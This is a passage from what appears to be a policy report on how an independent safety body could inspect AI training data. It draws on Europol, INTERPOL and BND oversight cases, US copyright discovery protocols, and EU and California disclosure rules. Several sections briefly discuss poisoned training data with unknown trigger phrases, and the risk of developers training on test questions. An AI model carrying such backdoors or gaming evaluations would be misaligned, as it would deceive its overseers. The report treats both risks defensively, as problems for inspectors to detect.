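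The inspectors found almost no documents on monitoring the training that were written while staff were developing the models. Everything they received about development was, they wrote, "drafted after the development stopped" and reflected only part of the data and AI unit's work. They also found that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or poor statistical accuracy. Europol's analysts thought the models were very unlikely to implicate an innocent person, and the agency never used the models in an investigation. According to Solomon, the EDPS completed its inspection report in December 2022, more than a year after the visit.

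Europol staff and national police forces had read the messages. The EDPS could have read them too, because the Europol Regulation gives it access to all the personal data it needs for an inquiry, and no member state can veto this. It must consult the national data-protection authorities before acting on data from their countries, but it does not need their consent. The interviews and system checks that Europol describes did not require anyone to read messages, though the third team may have seen some. Ten people reading for two eight-hour days, at five seconds a message, would have got through only about 115,000, or a fifth of one per cent of the dataset.

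If the EDPS had seen only the records, it would have found a project whose poor paperwork later improved. A reviewer who received only the later documents might even have been satisfied. The inspectors could tell these documents were incomplete because they also questioned staff and examined the systems.

This is good evidence against relying on records that a developer writes afterwards. It is much weaker evidence for reading raw data, because the messages would not have shown how Europol trained its models either. The inspectors needed notes and automatic logs made during training, which a developer has to start keeping before anyone asks for them.

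### Europol's powers and supervision since 2022

In June 2022 the EU gave Europol an explicit power to use police data for research and innovation. According to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), Europol must assess the risks of each project, consult its data protection and fundamental rights officers, inform the European Data Protection Supervisor, and get consent from whoever supplied the data. Staff then copy the data into an isolated computing environment, where only authorised people can use it, and delete the copy when the project ends.

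A member state can therefore keep its data out of a research project, but once it has agreed to their use, it cannot block an inspection by the EDPS. This arrangement would suit a joint laboratory much better than asking every originator for consent before each inspection.

The deletion rule makes later inspection harder. The 2022 law also requires Europol to keep a full description of how it trains, tests and validates its algorithms, but once the data is deleted, inspectors have little else to examine. They can compare the description with the data only while the project is still running.

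Europol has been slow to use the new power. It finished the isolated environment in 2023. By December 2025 it had completed one tool there, which removes background noise from audio recordings, and was planning others to detect deepfake faces and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, as well as a translation model for a rare language.

The same reform made it easier for Europol to start new kinds of processing. Europol used to have to consult the EDPS about processing that posed "specific" risks, but now has to do so only when the risks are high. The EDPS has at most two and a half months to reply, down from four, and in urgent cases Europol can begin before it receives the opinion.

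Legislators can also undo an overseer's decision. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete old datasets in which nobody had separated suspects from victims, witnesses and other people. A law passed that June gave Europol 18 months to sort such data, or up to 36 in justified cases, and set special rules for datasets Europol already held. The EDPS challenged the law in court, and in December 2025 the European Commission said the case was still pending. The founders of a joint laboratory would have similar power over their safety body, because they would supply the data and could rewrite the rules for inspecting it.

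In July 2025 the EDPS inspected Europol again, examining its facial-recognition system among other subjects. The EDPS found that the system's logs did not record how closely each face had matched or the order in which candidates appeared on the screen. By default, the logs kept only the latest 250,000 entries rather than the last three years' worth. Europol could not produce logs showing that it had deleted images when it should have. Inspectors found these faults by checking the system itself, whereas a written policy could describe proper logging without revealing any of them.

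Parliamentary overseers have received much less. Europol's director told them in February 2025 that the agency had sent the EDPS ten impact assessments, covering seven models in development and three new ones. According to Solomon, when the overseers asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, Europol sent four pages of general description.

Even the EDPS can inspect only the systems it knows about. Computer Weekly's *MEPs call for greater scrutiny of Europol following concerns over Shadow IT* summarises journalists' 2026 reports that Europol had kept petabytes of crime data on a network that ran for years without regulators' scrutiny. According to Biometric Update's *Europol operated shadow IT systems without data safeguards*, the data came from member states' police, with some from the American FBI. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* draws on leaked emails, internal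 documents and whistleblowers, some of whom believed that one of the unofficial tools might still be in use. A right to read raw data and a duty to keep records would not have helped an inspector who did not know the network existed. A safety body therefore needs an independent way to find out what data a laboratory holds, such as server lists and storage bills, and a protected channel for staff to report concerns.

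The rules may soon change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would add a duty to keep records of how EU agencies process police data, and extend the EDPS's powers over Europol to similar agencies. A parallel proposal would revise Europol's mandate. The EDPS responded to that proposal in August by calling for strong safeguards and real oversight, according to Eunews' *Europol* (2026).

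### INTERPOL's Commission for the Control of Files

INTERPOL is an organisation through which police in 196 countries exchange information. Each country has a national central bureau, which enters data into INTERPOL's systems on subjects such as wanted people and stolen passports. The bureau remains responsible for its data and can stop other countries' bureaus from seeing it. INTERPOL also publishes Red Notices, which are requests to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person pending extradition.

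The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files checks that data supplied by member countries complies with the organisation's rules, which forbid it to take up political, military, religious or racial matters. The seven-member commission is independent of INTERPOL's management. Under its statute, in force since 2017, it has free and unlimited access to all data in INTERPOL's information system. It does not need consent from the bureau that supplied a file, even if that bureau has hidden the file from every other country. INTERPOL's members have thus accepted full access for a common overseer while each keeps strict control over which other members can see its data.

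The limits apply mainly to what the commission may tell others. If a man asks whether INTERPOL holds a file on him, the commission can read the file at once, but it must consult the national bureau before disclosing anything to him. The bureau can ask it to withhold information to protect national security, an investigation or another person's rights. The bureau must give reasons, and it should indicate whether the commission can at least release a summary. If the bureau gives no reasons, the commission still can't disclose the information on that ground alone, but it may take the lack of reasons into account when it decides the case, and the bureau's entry could be removed from the database as a result.

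A safety body could use the same rule. If a state refused to explain where a dataset came from, the body would not publish the data or show it to other members, but it could count the refusal as a reason to keep the dataset out of training.

The commission can access only INTERPOL's own systems. The police file behind a Red Notice stays in the country that requested it, and the commission has to ask that country's INTERPOL bureau for documents such as the arrest warrant. A safety body with equivalent access at a joint laboratory could read everything on the laboratory's servers, but not the originals held by the hospital or ministry that supplied the data. It could find dangerous text in a dataset but might not discover that the supplier had removed or altered items before sending it.

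One of the best-known cases shows why a brief record is not enough. In 2013 the commission, working under earlier rules, reviewed data that Russia had supplied on Bill Browder, an investor who was campaigning for sanctions against Russian officials. Russia was prosecuting him for financial crimes, so a record listing only the country, the offence and the warrant would have looked ordinary. The commission concluded that the case was predominantly political, and INTERPOL deleted the data. The commission relied on the circumstances of the case, many of them public, as well as the file, which might not have been enough on its own.

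### The German dispute over American search terms

In the third case, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched intercepted communications for the US National Security Agency (NSA) at a listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The NSA supplied search terms, known as selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The BND ran them and sent back the results. A 2002 agreement between the two countries limited the surveillance of European targets, and the BND used filters to remove selectors that broke the agreement or harmed German interests.

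By 2015 the BND had rejected about 40,000 American terms. A German parliamentary committee investigating foreign surveillance asked for the list of these terms, but the government refused. It argued that the list did not belong to Germany alone, and that handing it over without American consent would breach a promise of confidentiality and damage cooperation between the two services.

The government instead appointed Kurt Graulich, a former judge of Germany's Federal Administrative Court, to read the list and report on it. He found that the NSA had broken the agreement and that many of the rejected terms targeted government bodies in European countries. The committee received his findings but was never given the list.

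Graulich was the only person outside the BND and the government who read the raw data. The German government authorised his access but held that the committee's access depended on the United States. The records alone would have shown an agreement that protected Europeans and a system of filters to enforce it, but Graulich learned from the list that the partner had repeatedly sent terms the agreement did not allow. Because he read only the rejected terms, he could not establish how many improper ones had passed through the filters unnoticed. An inspector who reads only what a laboratory's filters removed from a web crawl would have the same problem.

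Opposition parties took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that someone the government had chosen could not replace the committee. The Court ruled for the government in October 2016. It accepted that parliament has a right to evidence, but gave more weight to the risk that foreign services would stop sharing information with Germany. It also took into account that the committee had already learned much of what it wanted to know from Graulich's report and the government's other answers.

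In May 2020 the Court took a firmer position on oversight in a separate case that journalists brought against the law on the BND's foreign surveillance. It held much of that law unconstitutional and required continuous, independent legal oversight with full access to the BND's files. The BND may not use the third-party rule to block this oversight, and must ensure through its agreements with foreign services that the overseers do not count as third parties. In response, Parliament created the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022.

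The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile because they concerned different kinds of bodies. The 2016 case was about a committee of politicians, some of whom wanted to make the affair public. A partner service has more reason to fear a leak from such a committee than from the small specialist body in the 2020 case, which was under a strict duty of secrecy. The 2020 ruling also made the BND responsible for negotiating suitable terms in advance, so that a partner would not object unexpectedly in the middle of an inquiry.

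The Court could bind only German authorities, so the United States could still send less information if it disliked the new arrangements. For a joint laboratory, a treaty clause approving disclosure to the safety body in advance would reduce that risk.

### Reading by a trusted delegate

Graulich's appointment is an example of reading by a trusted delegate, in which one person examines the raw data for people who aren't allowed to see it and reports what they need to know. Commercial courts and arms-control agreements use similar arrangements. Using a delegate suits a dataset that is small enough to read but too sensitive to circulate, such as the restricted technical reports in the four-dataset example.

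Who chooses the delegate affects whether others trust the report. The German government picked Graulich while it was defending its own intelligence service's conduct, and the opposition distrusted his report partly for that reason. In a joint laboratory, the other members could propose several candidates and let the supplying state choose among them. The state could then reject someone it considered a spy but could not appoint its own official.

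The delegate also has to understand the material. A retired judge can compare a list of search terms with an agreement, though he would need technicians to explain how the terms worked. It takes a chemist to judge whether a report contains a dangerous step in producing a nerve agent. If the delegate has to rely on the supplying state's experts for this, the other members learn mainly what those experts think.

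The mandate should let the delegate see everything the laboratory received from that state, including items the laboratory decided not to use, and choose which items to read closely.

The supplying state will want to check the final report for secrets. If it removes technical details, the delegate should say how much the state removed. The other members would still have to take the conclusion on trust, as the German committee did. But they would have more reason to trust it than a provenance record from the supplying state, because the delegate has no stake in the result.

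### Differences from a joint laboratory

These overseers mostly looked for breaches of the law, which someone who knows the rules can often spot by reading the item. For example, an email address at a European ministry is suspicious in a list that is supposed to exclude such targets. Poisoned data may not be recognisable by reading it, even to a delegate with unlimited time. The cases therefore support giving a safety body access to raw data when it wants to know what the data contains or whether the laboratory had permission to use it, but they offer little guidance on how to find out what the data does to a model.

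How overseers can inspect data also depends on its size. One determined person could read a list of 40,000 terms, but EncroChat's 60 million messages were too many for Europol's analysts, and a pretraining corpus is far larger. For data on that scale, the EDPS's approach of questioning staff and checking logs is more realistic than appointing someone to read it.

The BND depended on American intelligence and could not easily refuse the terms attached to it. A joint laboratory would be in a stronger position. It can usually train its model without any one state's reports, so it can insist on inspecting them before accepting them. Its position is weaker once training has begun.

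The laboratory's safety body should also arrive earlier than the EDPS did. The EDPS began asking questions within two days of hearing about the project, but its inspectors reached The Hague about six months after Europol says it stopped training. They had to reconstruct the work from interviews and documents that staff had written later. An inspector present during training can see which datasets the engineers load and ask about missing records while the people who should have written them still remember what they did.

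## Court-supervised inspections of training data

Authors, news publishers and record companies have sued several AI developers in US courts for training models on their work without permission. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial through a process called discovery, and a judge can order a company to comply. Plaintiffs have used discovery to send lawyers and technical experts to examine training data. These inspections are the best-documented cases of outsiders reading a commercial developer's raw data, because many of the rules, complaints and rulings are public.

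Inspecting training data can decide a case. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a federal court found infringement without a trial after seeing copied text in Ross's training data (Rao and Crudo, 2025, *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation*).

### The Tremblay protocol

Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors sued OpenAI over the books it had used to train its models. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on rules for inspecting the training data, and a federal magistrate judge in California adopted them, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party view this data. Lawyers already had similar rules for reading a company's source code, and they adapted those. An inspection under the protocol works like this:

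1. The authors' side chooses lawyers and experts who may see the most confidential material in the case. Each of them signs a non-disclosure agreement.
2. At OpenAI's San Francisco office they show identification, sign a visitors' log and leave their electronic devices outside a secure room.
3. In the room they use a computer with no connection to the internet or to any shared network.
4. A guide on the computer, called a README file, lists the data and explains its layout, its format and how to search it.
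5. The inspectors may take notes and ask OpenAI for printouts, but may not copy any data themselves.

Other cases borrowed these rules and changed some details. The New York Times and the Daily News agreed on a version with OpenAI in October 2024, set out in *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. It allowed a secured laptop to connect to a larger host computer that held the data, and inspectors could arrange to leave search programs running day and night. Their notes could include statistics, such as the number of matches, but no training text. To get a printout, inspectors saved the passage in a folder with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to supply the printout or object, and the court could settle any remaining dispute. OpenAI could watch the inspectors only from outside the room, and only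 to prevent copying.

Authors suing Anthropic accepted similar terms in February 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025). Anthropic would supply an offline computer with Python and four common data-analysis packages. The plaintiffs could request other software with five days' notice.

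### Slow searches and lost results

The Tremblay plaintiffs had to cancel a search for one of their works because it was going to take more than six hours, according to Rao and Crudo. At that speed, a thousand separate searches run one after another would take at least 250 days. A better program would search for all the works at once, but without an index it would still have to read every file in full. Reading 300 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about three and a half days.

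The news publishers had more trouble. In a joint letter with OpenAI on 1 November 2024, The New York Times and Daily News told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and had found millions of the publishers' works, but couldn't tell how many more there were. They said the system had failed or become unavailable nearly a dozen times in the first week alone. They complained that OpenAI had refused or delayed some of their software and shut down searches while they were running.

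OpenAI gave a different account in the same letter. It said it had organised several hundred terabytes of text for the plaintiffs, built a powerful machine to search it and installed hundreds of software tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly constructed searches that overwhelmed the file system, and said the disruptions stopped once the publishers' consultants managed the machine's resources properly. The letter does not establish who was at fault, but on either account the inspectors needed good engineers of their own and a lot of help from the company they were inspecting.

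The two sides also disagreed about who should search the training data. The publishers wanted the court to make OpenAI identify which of their works it had trained on. OpenAI replied that the publishers' formal requests covered nearly 20 million works and amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. It offered to run some of the more clearly defined searches itself.

On 14 November OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search data from one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers) that the publishers were using. The publishers complained to the court later that month, having spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024). OpenAI recovered much of the data but not its file names or folder structure, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their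 articles had gone. OpenAI said that a configuration change requested by the publishers had caused the problem, and denied that any files were permanently lost (Yadav, *OpenAI’s Shocking Blunder*, 2024). Reports differ on how much work the publishers had to repeat. Karpan (*NYT To OpenAI*, 2024) reports a week's worth of results, while Yadav mentions weeks.

The publishers stored their findings on a machine that OpenAI's staff maintained, and a routine change was enough to ruin them, even without bad faith. A safety body should keep its search results, with file names and locations, on a system that only its own staff can alter. If the results quote licensed or personal data, that system can stay inside the laboratory's building.

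### Complete datasets and partial substitutes

Developers have several times offered plaintiffs part of a dataset, or a description of it, instead of the whole dataset. In Tremblay, the dispute was about English Colang, a dataset used to train GPT-4. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs, who are authors, argued that its web pages "very likely" contained their work. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs rejected this offer because it would not identify every infringement. A cut-off at that length would include most complete novels but miss a short story or a single chapter posted on a website.

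On 28 January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset. OpenAI had objected that this would put the data on a less secure system. The judge rejected that objection, as Atkins (2025) also reports in *OpenAI Must Hand Over GPT-4 Dataset In Authors' IP Fight*, and told the parties to write a stricter security protocol. The secure room seems to have made inspection harder. According to *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the dataset was apparently difficult to navigate under the inspection rules.

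In Kadrey v. Meta, another case brought by authors, the court limited what the plaintiffs could see. They wanted the post-training datasets that Meta had used to make its Llama models safer, and the much larger source data from which Meta had selected them. In an order of 8 January 2025, Judge Thomas Hixson required Meta to hand over the datasets used to stop Llama from violating intellectual property, but denied the request for the source data as "not proportional to the needs of the case" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*, 2025).

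Judge Hixson based the refusal on Meta's technical papers. According to the Llama 2 paper, Meta had set aside millions of examples from other suppliers and collected 27,540 better ones. The Llama 3 paper described extensive cleaning of the samples Meta had collected for a related safety model. He concluded that the source data was massive and of doubtful value. Rao and Crudo take the ruling as a sign that developers who document their training well may not have to open all their data.

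That is a fair reading, but it supports only a narrow use of records. A published description was enough for the judge to decide whether a huge collection was worth the trouble of producing. He did not use the papers to establish what was in the datasets Meta had trained on. An engineer's testimony had left it unclear whether those datasets contained the authors' text, so the judge let the authors look at them. Meta argued that any such text would only repeat part of the pretraining data it had already handed over. The judge thought this was probably true but still ordered production, because Meta might have copied the books again for a different training task.

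In both cases, the court ordered access to complete datasets that the developer had trained on. Meta had discarded most of the material that the court refused to order in Kadrey. A safety body could usually accept the same division between used and discarded text, since discarded text has no direct effect on the model. It would need some of the source data to test a filter, but a sample might be enough.

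The Kadrey order also excluded data that a safety body would especially want. The plaintiffs asked for books in the datasets that Meta used for its other safety categories, including indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation and violent crimes. Judge Hixson refused, partly because those topics were unrelated to the plaintiffs' request for evidence about copyrighted output. Litigants get only what is relevant to their claims, so a safety body with similar powers could have to argue for the relevance of each new set of data it wanted to inspect.

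### ChatGPT conversations as a test of substitution

A later dispute in New York concerned 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These are evidence of what the model produced rather than what OpenAI trained it on, but the argument over substitution was much the same. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In a letter the next month, OpenAI (2025) described finding them partly by n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that two texts share. This works well for copied passages but can miss a close paraphrase.

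Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, including conversations that seemed irrelevant, because a complete analysis required them. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected to handing over 20 million private conversations and cited research on the failures of anonymisation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, relying on the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order to protect users, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text.

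These rulings help a safety body that wants to choose its own sample. If it sees only the items that matched a developer's search, it cannot tell how common a problem is or what the search missed. But the courts' sample sizes suit fairly common events. One protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* used two samples of five million rows of conversation data each, with a formula from a music publisher's case against Anthropic. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced an article, a sample of five million would contain about 50 such conversations. If 250 documents among ten billion were poisoned, as in the earlier example, a sample of the same size would have only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of them.

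### Written answers, hash lists and audio matching

Plaintiffs can also ask a developer to describe its data in writing. In Kadrey, Meta admitted that its datasets contained "some text from" the authors' books, but argued that a more exact answer would require an enormous word-by-word comparison. In the *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 366* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Hixson found these answers hopelessly vague. He wrote that if a dataset appeared to contain a book, Meta could admit to "substantially all of the book" without proving that every word was there.

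Meta had given the authors a list of the contents of one dataset, Books3, and told the court that it knew of no such lists for the others. Meta may well have recorded where it obtained each dataset, but that would not show which books the dataset contains. A safety body that agreed to accept records instead of data could find that nobody had created the records it needed.

Some methods let plaintiffs check the data without reading all of it. Rao and Crudo suggest that a developer could provide an index of the works in a dataset, or a list of hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files produce the same hash, so an author can calculate the hash of her own book and look for it in the list. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so her file won't match the developer's copy if the developer has stripped out the page numbers. Hashing each paragraph separately would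 catch more copies, though it would still miss paraphrases. The author also has to trust that the developer hashed every file.

In UMG Recordings v. Uncharted Labs, a case against the company behind the AI music generator Udio, the defendant let the plaintiffs run Audible Magic on the audio in its training data. Audible Magic identifies recordings from features of their sound, so it can recognise a song even if someone has converted it to another file format. Running the comparison themselves gives the plaintiffs better evidence than a list from the developer would.

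None of these methods works on data that a company has deleted. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had removed two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, before the lawsuits began. In October 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages on subjects including the deletion of material from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports. These messages may show why staff deleted a dataset, but they are unlikely to list its contents.

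### What a safety body can copy

Copyright plaintiffs know what they are looking for. The news publishers gave OpenAI the titles, web addresses and full text of their articles, and their experts could search for these. A safety body also knows what to look for when it checks whether a corpus contains its own test questions, a published weapons protocol or pages from a website that had opted out of training, so it can use the plaintiffs' methods almost unchanged. However, it should keep test questions away from the developer's staff, because the developer could train the next model on them.

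The plaintiffs' methods are much less useful for finding poisoned data when the trigger phrase is unknown. The safety body's experts would have to look for odd patterns, such as thousands of pages with the same unusual sentence, and then test whether those pages affect a model. This takes far more computing power than a secured laptop provides, and the experts may have to write software for it during the inspection. A rule requiring five or seven days' notice for each new tool would slow them badly.

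| Rule in the lawsuits | Change for a safety body |
|---|---|
| The developer approves search software in advance | Inspectors may write and run their own programs on the isolated system |
| A request for a printout gives the file name and line number | An independent custodian handles requests, so the developer does not learn what the inspectors suspect |
| The inspectors can see data relevant to the plaintiffs' claims | The inspectors can see everything the model was trained on, and samples of what the developer filtered out |
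| A judge settles disputes | The founders appoint an arbitrator who must decide within a few days |

The choice of custodian matters most if someone at the laboratory may have planted the data, because a laboratory that keeps custody may learn what the inspectors are searching for. In the New York case, OpenAI's staff could not be in the room during the publishers' searches, but the company still learned enough about the searches to blame them for overwhelming the system.

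The lawsuits are less helpful on the legal limits on access, because discovery is backed by a court's authority, whereas a safety body may have to rely on a licence or a copyright exception. Foreign citizens could take part under the New York protocol, which accepted identity documents from an inspector's own country, but the disputes there were about trade secrets and privacy, not state secrets. The plaintiffs also depended on OpenAI to find the right datasets. OpenAI had promised to provide the pretraining data it could locate "after a reasonable search", and the inspection rules gave the plaintiffs no way to verify that this was the data the models were trained on.

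Litigation is also slow. The Tremblay plaintiffs sued in 2023 and had no agreed inspection rules until September 2024. The combined copyright cases against OpenAI were still pending in New York when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) there on 1 September 2026. A safety body facing similar delays would be inspecting the training data of models that the developer had already replaced.

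## How provenance records compare with the contents of real datasets

A safety body without a court's powers will usually receive provenance records before any data, and may receive nothing else. How much it can learn from them depends on what their compilers were required to record and how accurately they recorded it. Researchers can test this on open datasets by comparing the records with the items they describe.

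### Standard forms of documentation

A brief for the Virginia General Assembly describes two of the best-known standards for documenting datasets, datasheets and data statements. Gebru and colleagues modelled the datasheet on the documents that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers explain why they built the dataset, what it consists of, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the items, and how they expect people to use, distribute and maintain it. Data statements are for language datasets and add details such as the language variety and the background of the people who labelled the data.

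The Open Data Institute says that Hugging Face encourages its users to write similar "dataset cards". A format called Croissant makes this kind of information readable by software. A laboratory with thousands of datasets could use such a format to find every record that has no licence, but not to check whether the completed fields are accurate.

Many such tools exist, and *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic works on documenting datasets. Getting people to use the tools is harder. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a study of Hugging Face in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model. An EU law and a California law now make some documentation compulsory.

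### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. For models released earlier, companies have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the six-page form.

In the first part, the provider identifies the model and gives the amount of training data in broad ranges. The second part covers public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, users' data, synthetic data (generated by AI models) and any other sources. In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

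Providers must give the most detail on the form about crawled websites. According to Pinsent Masons, they must list the sites that supplied the most data, which for a large company means the top 10 per cent of domains. They must disclose much less about licensed data, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. A joint laboratory could therefore report its news archive by ticking a box, without naming the publisher.

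Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not carry out content-level audits to compare summaries with the data, though it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. The public summary is meant mainly to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights. The AI Office can demand fuller documentation in confidence, so a poor public summary does not prove that a company's internal records are poor.

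### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example from a leading developer. The table compares it with the five inspection questions.

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | One named dataset, one named crawler and broad categories of other sources | Partly |
| Did OpenAI have permission to use it? | Its policy on website opt-outs, but no licence terms or partners' names | Partly |
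| What does it contain? | Types of media, size ranges and general subjects | In outline |
| Is it the data on which OpenAI trained the model? | OpenAI's own statement, with no means of checking it | No |
| What does it do to the model? | Nothing | No |

OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it gave categories instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, it ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

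Some answers are more useful, such as OpenAI's disclosure that it trained on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex users, subject to those users' settings. OpenAI also named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data, so if GPT-6 Astra showed an unusual behaviour, an inspector could check whether those models show it too.

The form does not explain why OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, when the company did not exist until December 2015 and announced its crawler, GPTBot, in 2023. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. Both dates could be right if OpenAI obtained older pages from someone else's archive. A safety body would have to ask which archive, to establish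 where the data came from and whether OpenAI had permission to use it.

OpenAI also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A later version could include newer data, so an inspector would need to know which release each dataset went into.

OpenAI discloses very little that helps answer the third question for dangerous content. It states that it filtered the data for quality and safety, and that its measures against illegal material "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. An inspector can't tell from this whether OpenAI removed protocols for growing pathogens, or how much of this material its filters missed.

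### How well developers comply with the EU rules

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades these summaries. With Gahntz, they turned the EU form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether an answer was clear. They gave each answer full, half or no marks, weighted important questions more heavily, and combined the results into grades for transparency and usefulness.

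In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, including one Microsoft document that resembled the form but did not claim to be a summary under the Act. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In it, Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

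These grades measure how well a company completed the form, and nobody compared the answers with the training data. A company can also score well because it has little to disclose. Bria AI received an A for usefulness partly because it reported using only licensed data, for which the form requires few details.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had published no summaries by March 2026. Many summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and counted 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Small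 open developers such as Pleias had most of the top grades. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ and a D+, which was typical for a leading company.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so an inspector who knew the version could download the same pages without asking the developer. For public data, a precise provenance record can therefore give inspectors access to the contents, although they would still need to know which pages the developer had filtered out.

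Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about training data and other subjects. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed some questions. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, quotes the company describing its sources in terms that would fit most leading models: "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data, contractors' work, users' conversations and internally generated data.

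### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public, including those released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. According to Popular AI, developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number and types of data points, any purchases or licences, copyright, personal information, data cleaning, and the dates of collection and first use. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair-competition law.

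OpenAI and Anthropic kept their first disclosures general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Johnston points out in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic put the size of its training data at "billions of tokens", far fewer than the trillions Meta used for Llama 3. California's law requires developers to say whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information, and Anthropic replied that its datasets may, to the extent that such information is present.

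Johnston also compares the disclosure with what lawsuits had revealed. Anthropic had a project to buy and scan printed books and had downloaded pirated collections, but its disclosure specifically mentions neither. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only a high-level summary, and that downloading a book does not mean training a released model on it. To settle the second point, someone would have to examine the training data or a reliable log of it. Despite these omissions, Johnston considers Anthropic's disclosure the longest and in many respects the most detailed among its peers.

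AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose what a safety body most wants to know. Johnston criticises the law for not covering whether datasets contain child-abuse images, information about biological weapons, or questions from the tests that developers use to evaluate models. Even a complete and accurate disclosure could omit all three. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this as a gap between the aims of transparency laws and the information they require.

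xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It also argued that the law is too vague and forces the company to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. California answered that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

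On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in the appeal supporting greater transparency. At the 18 November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

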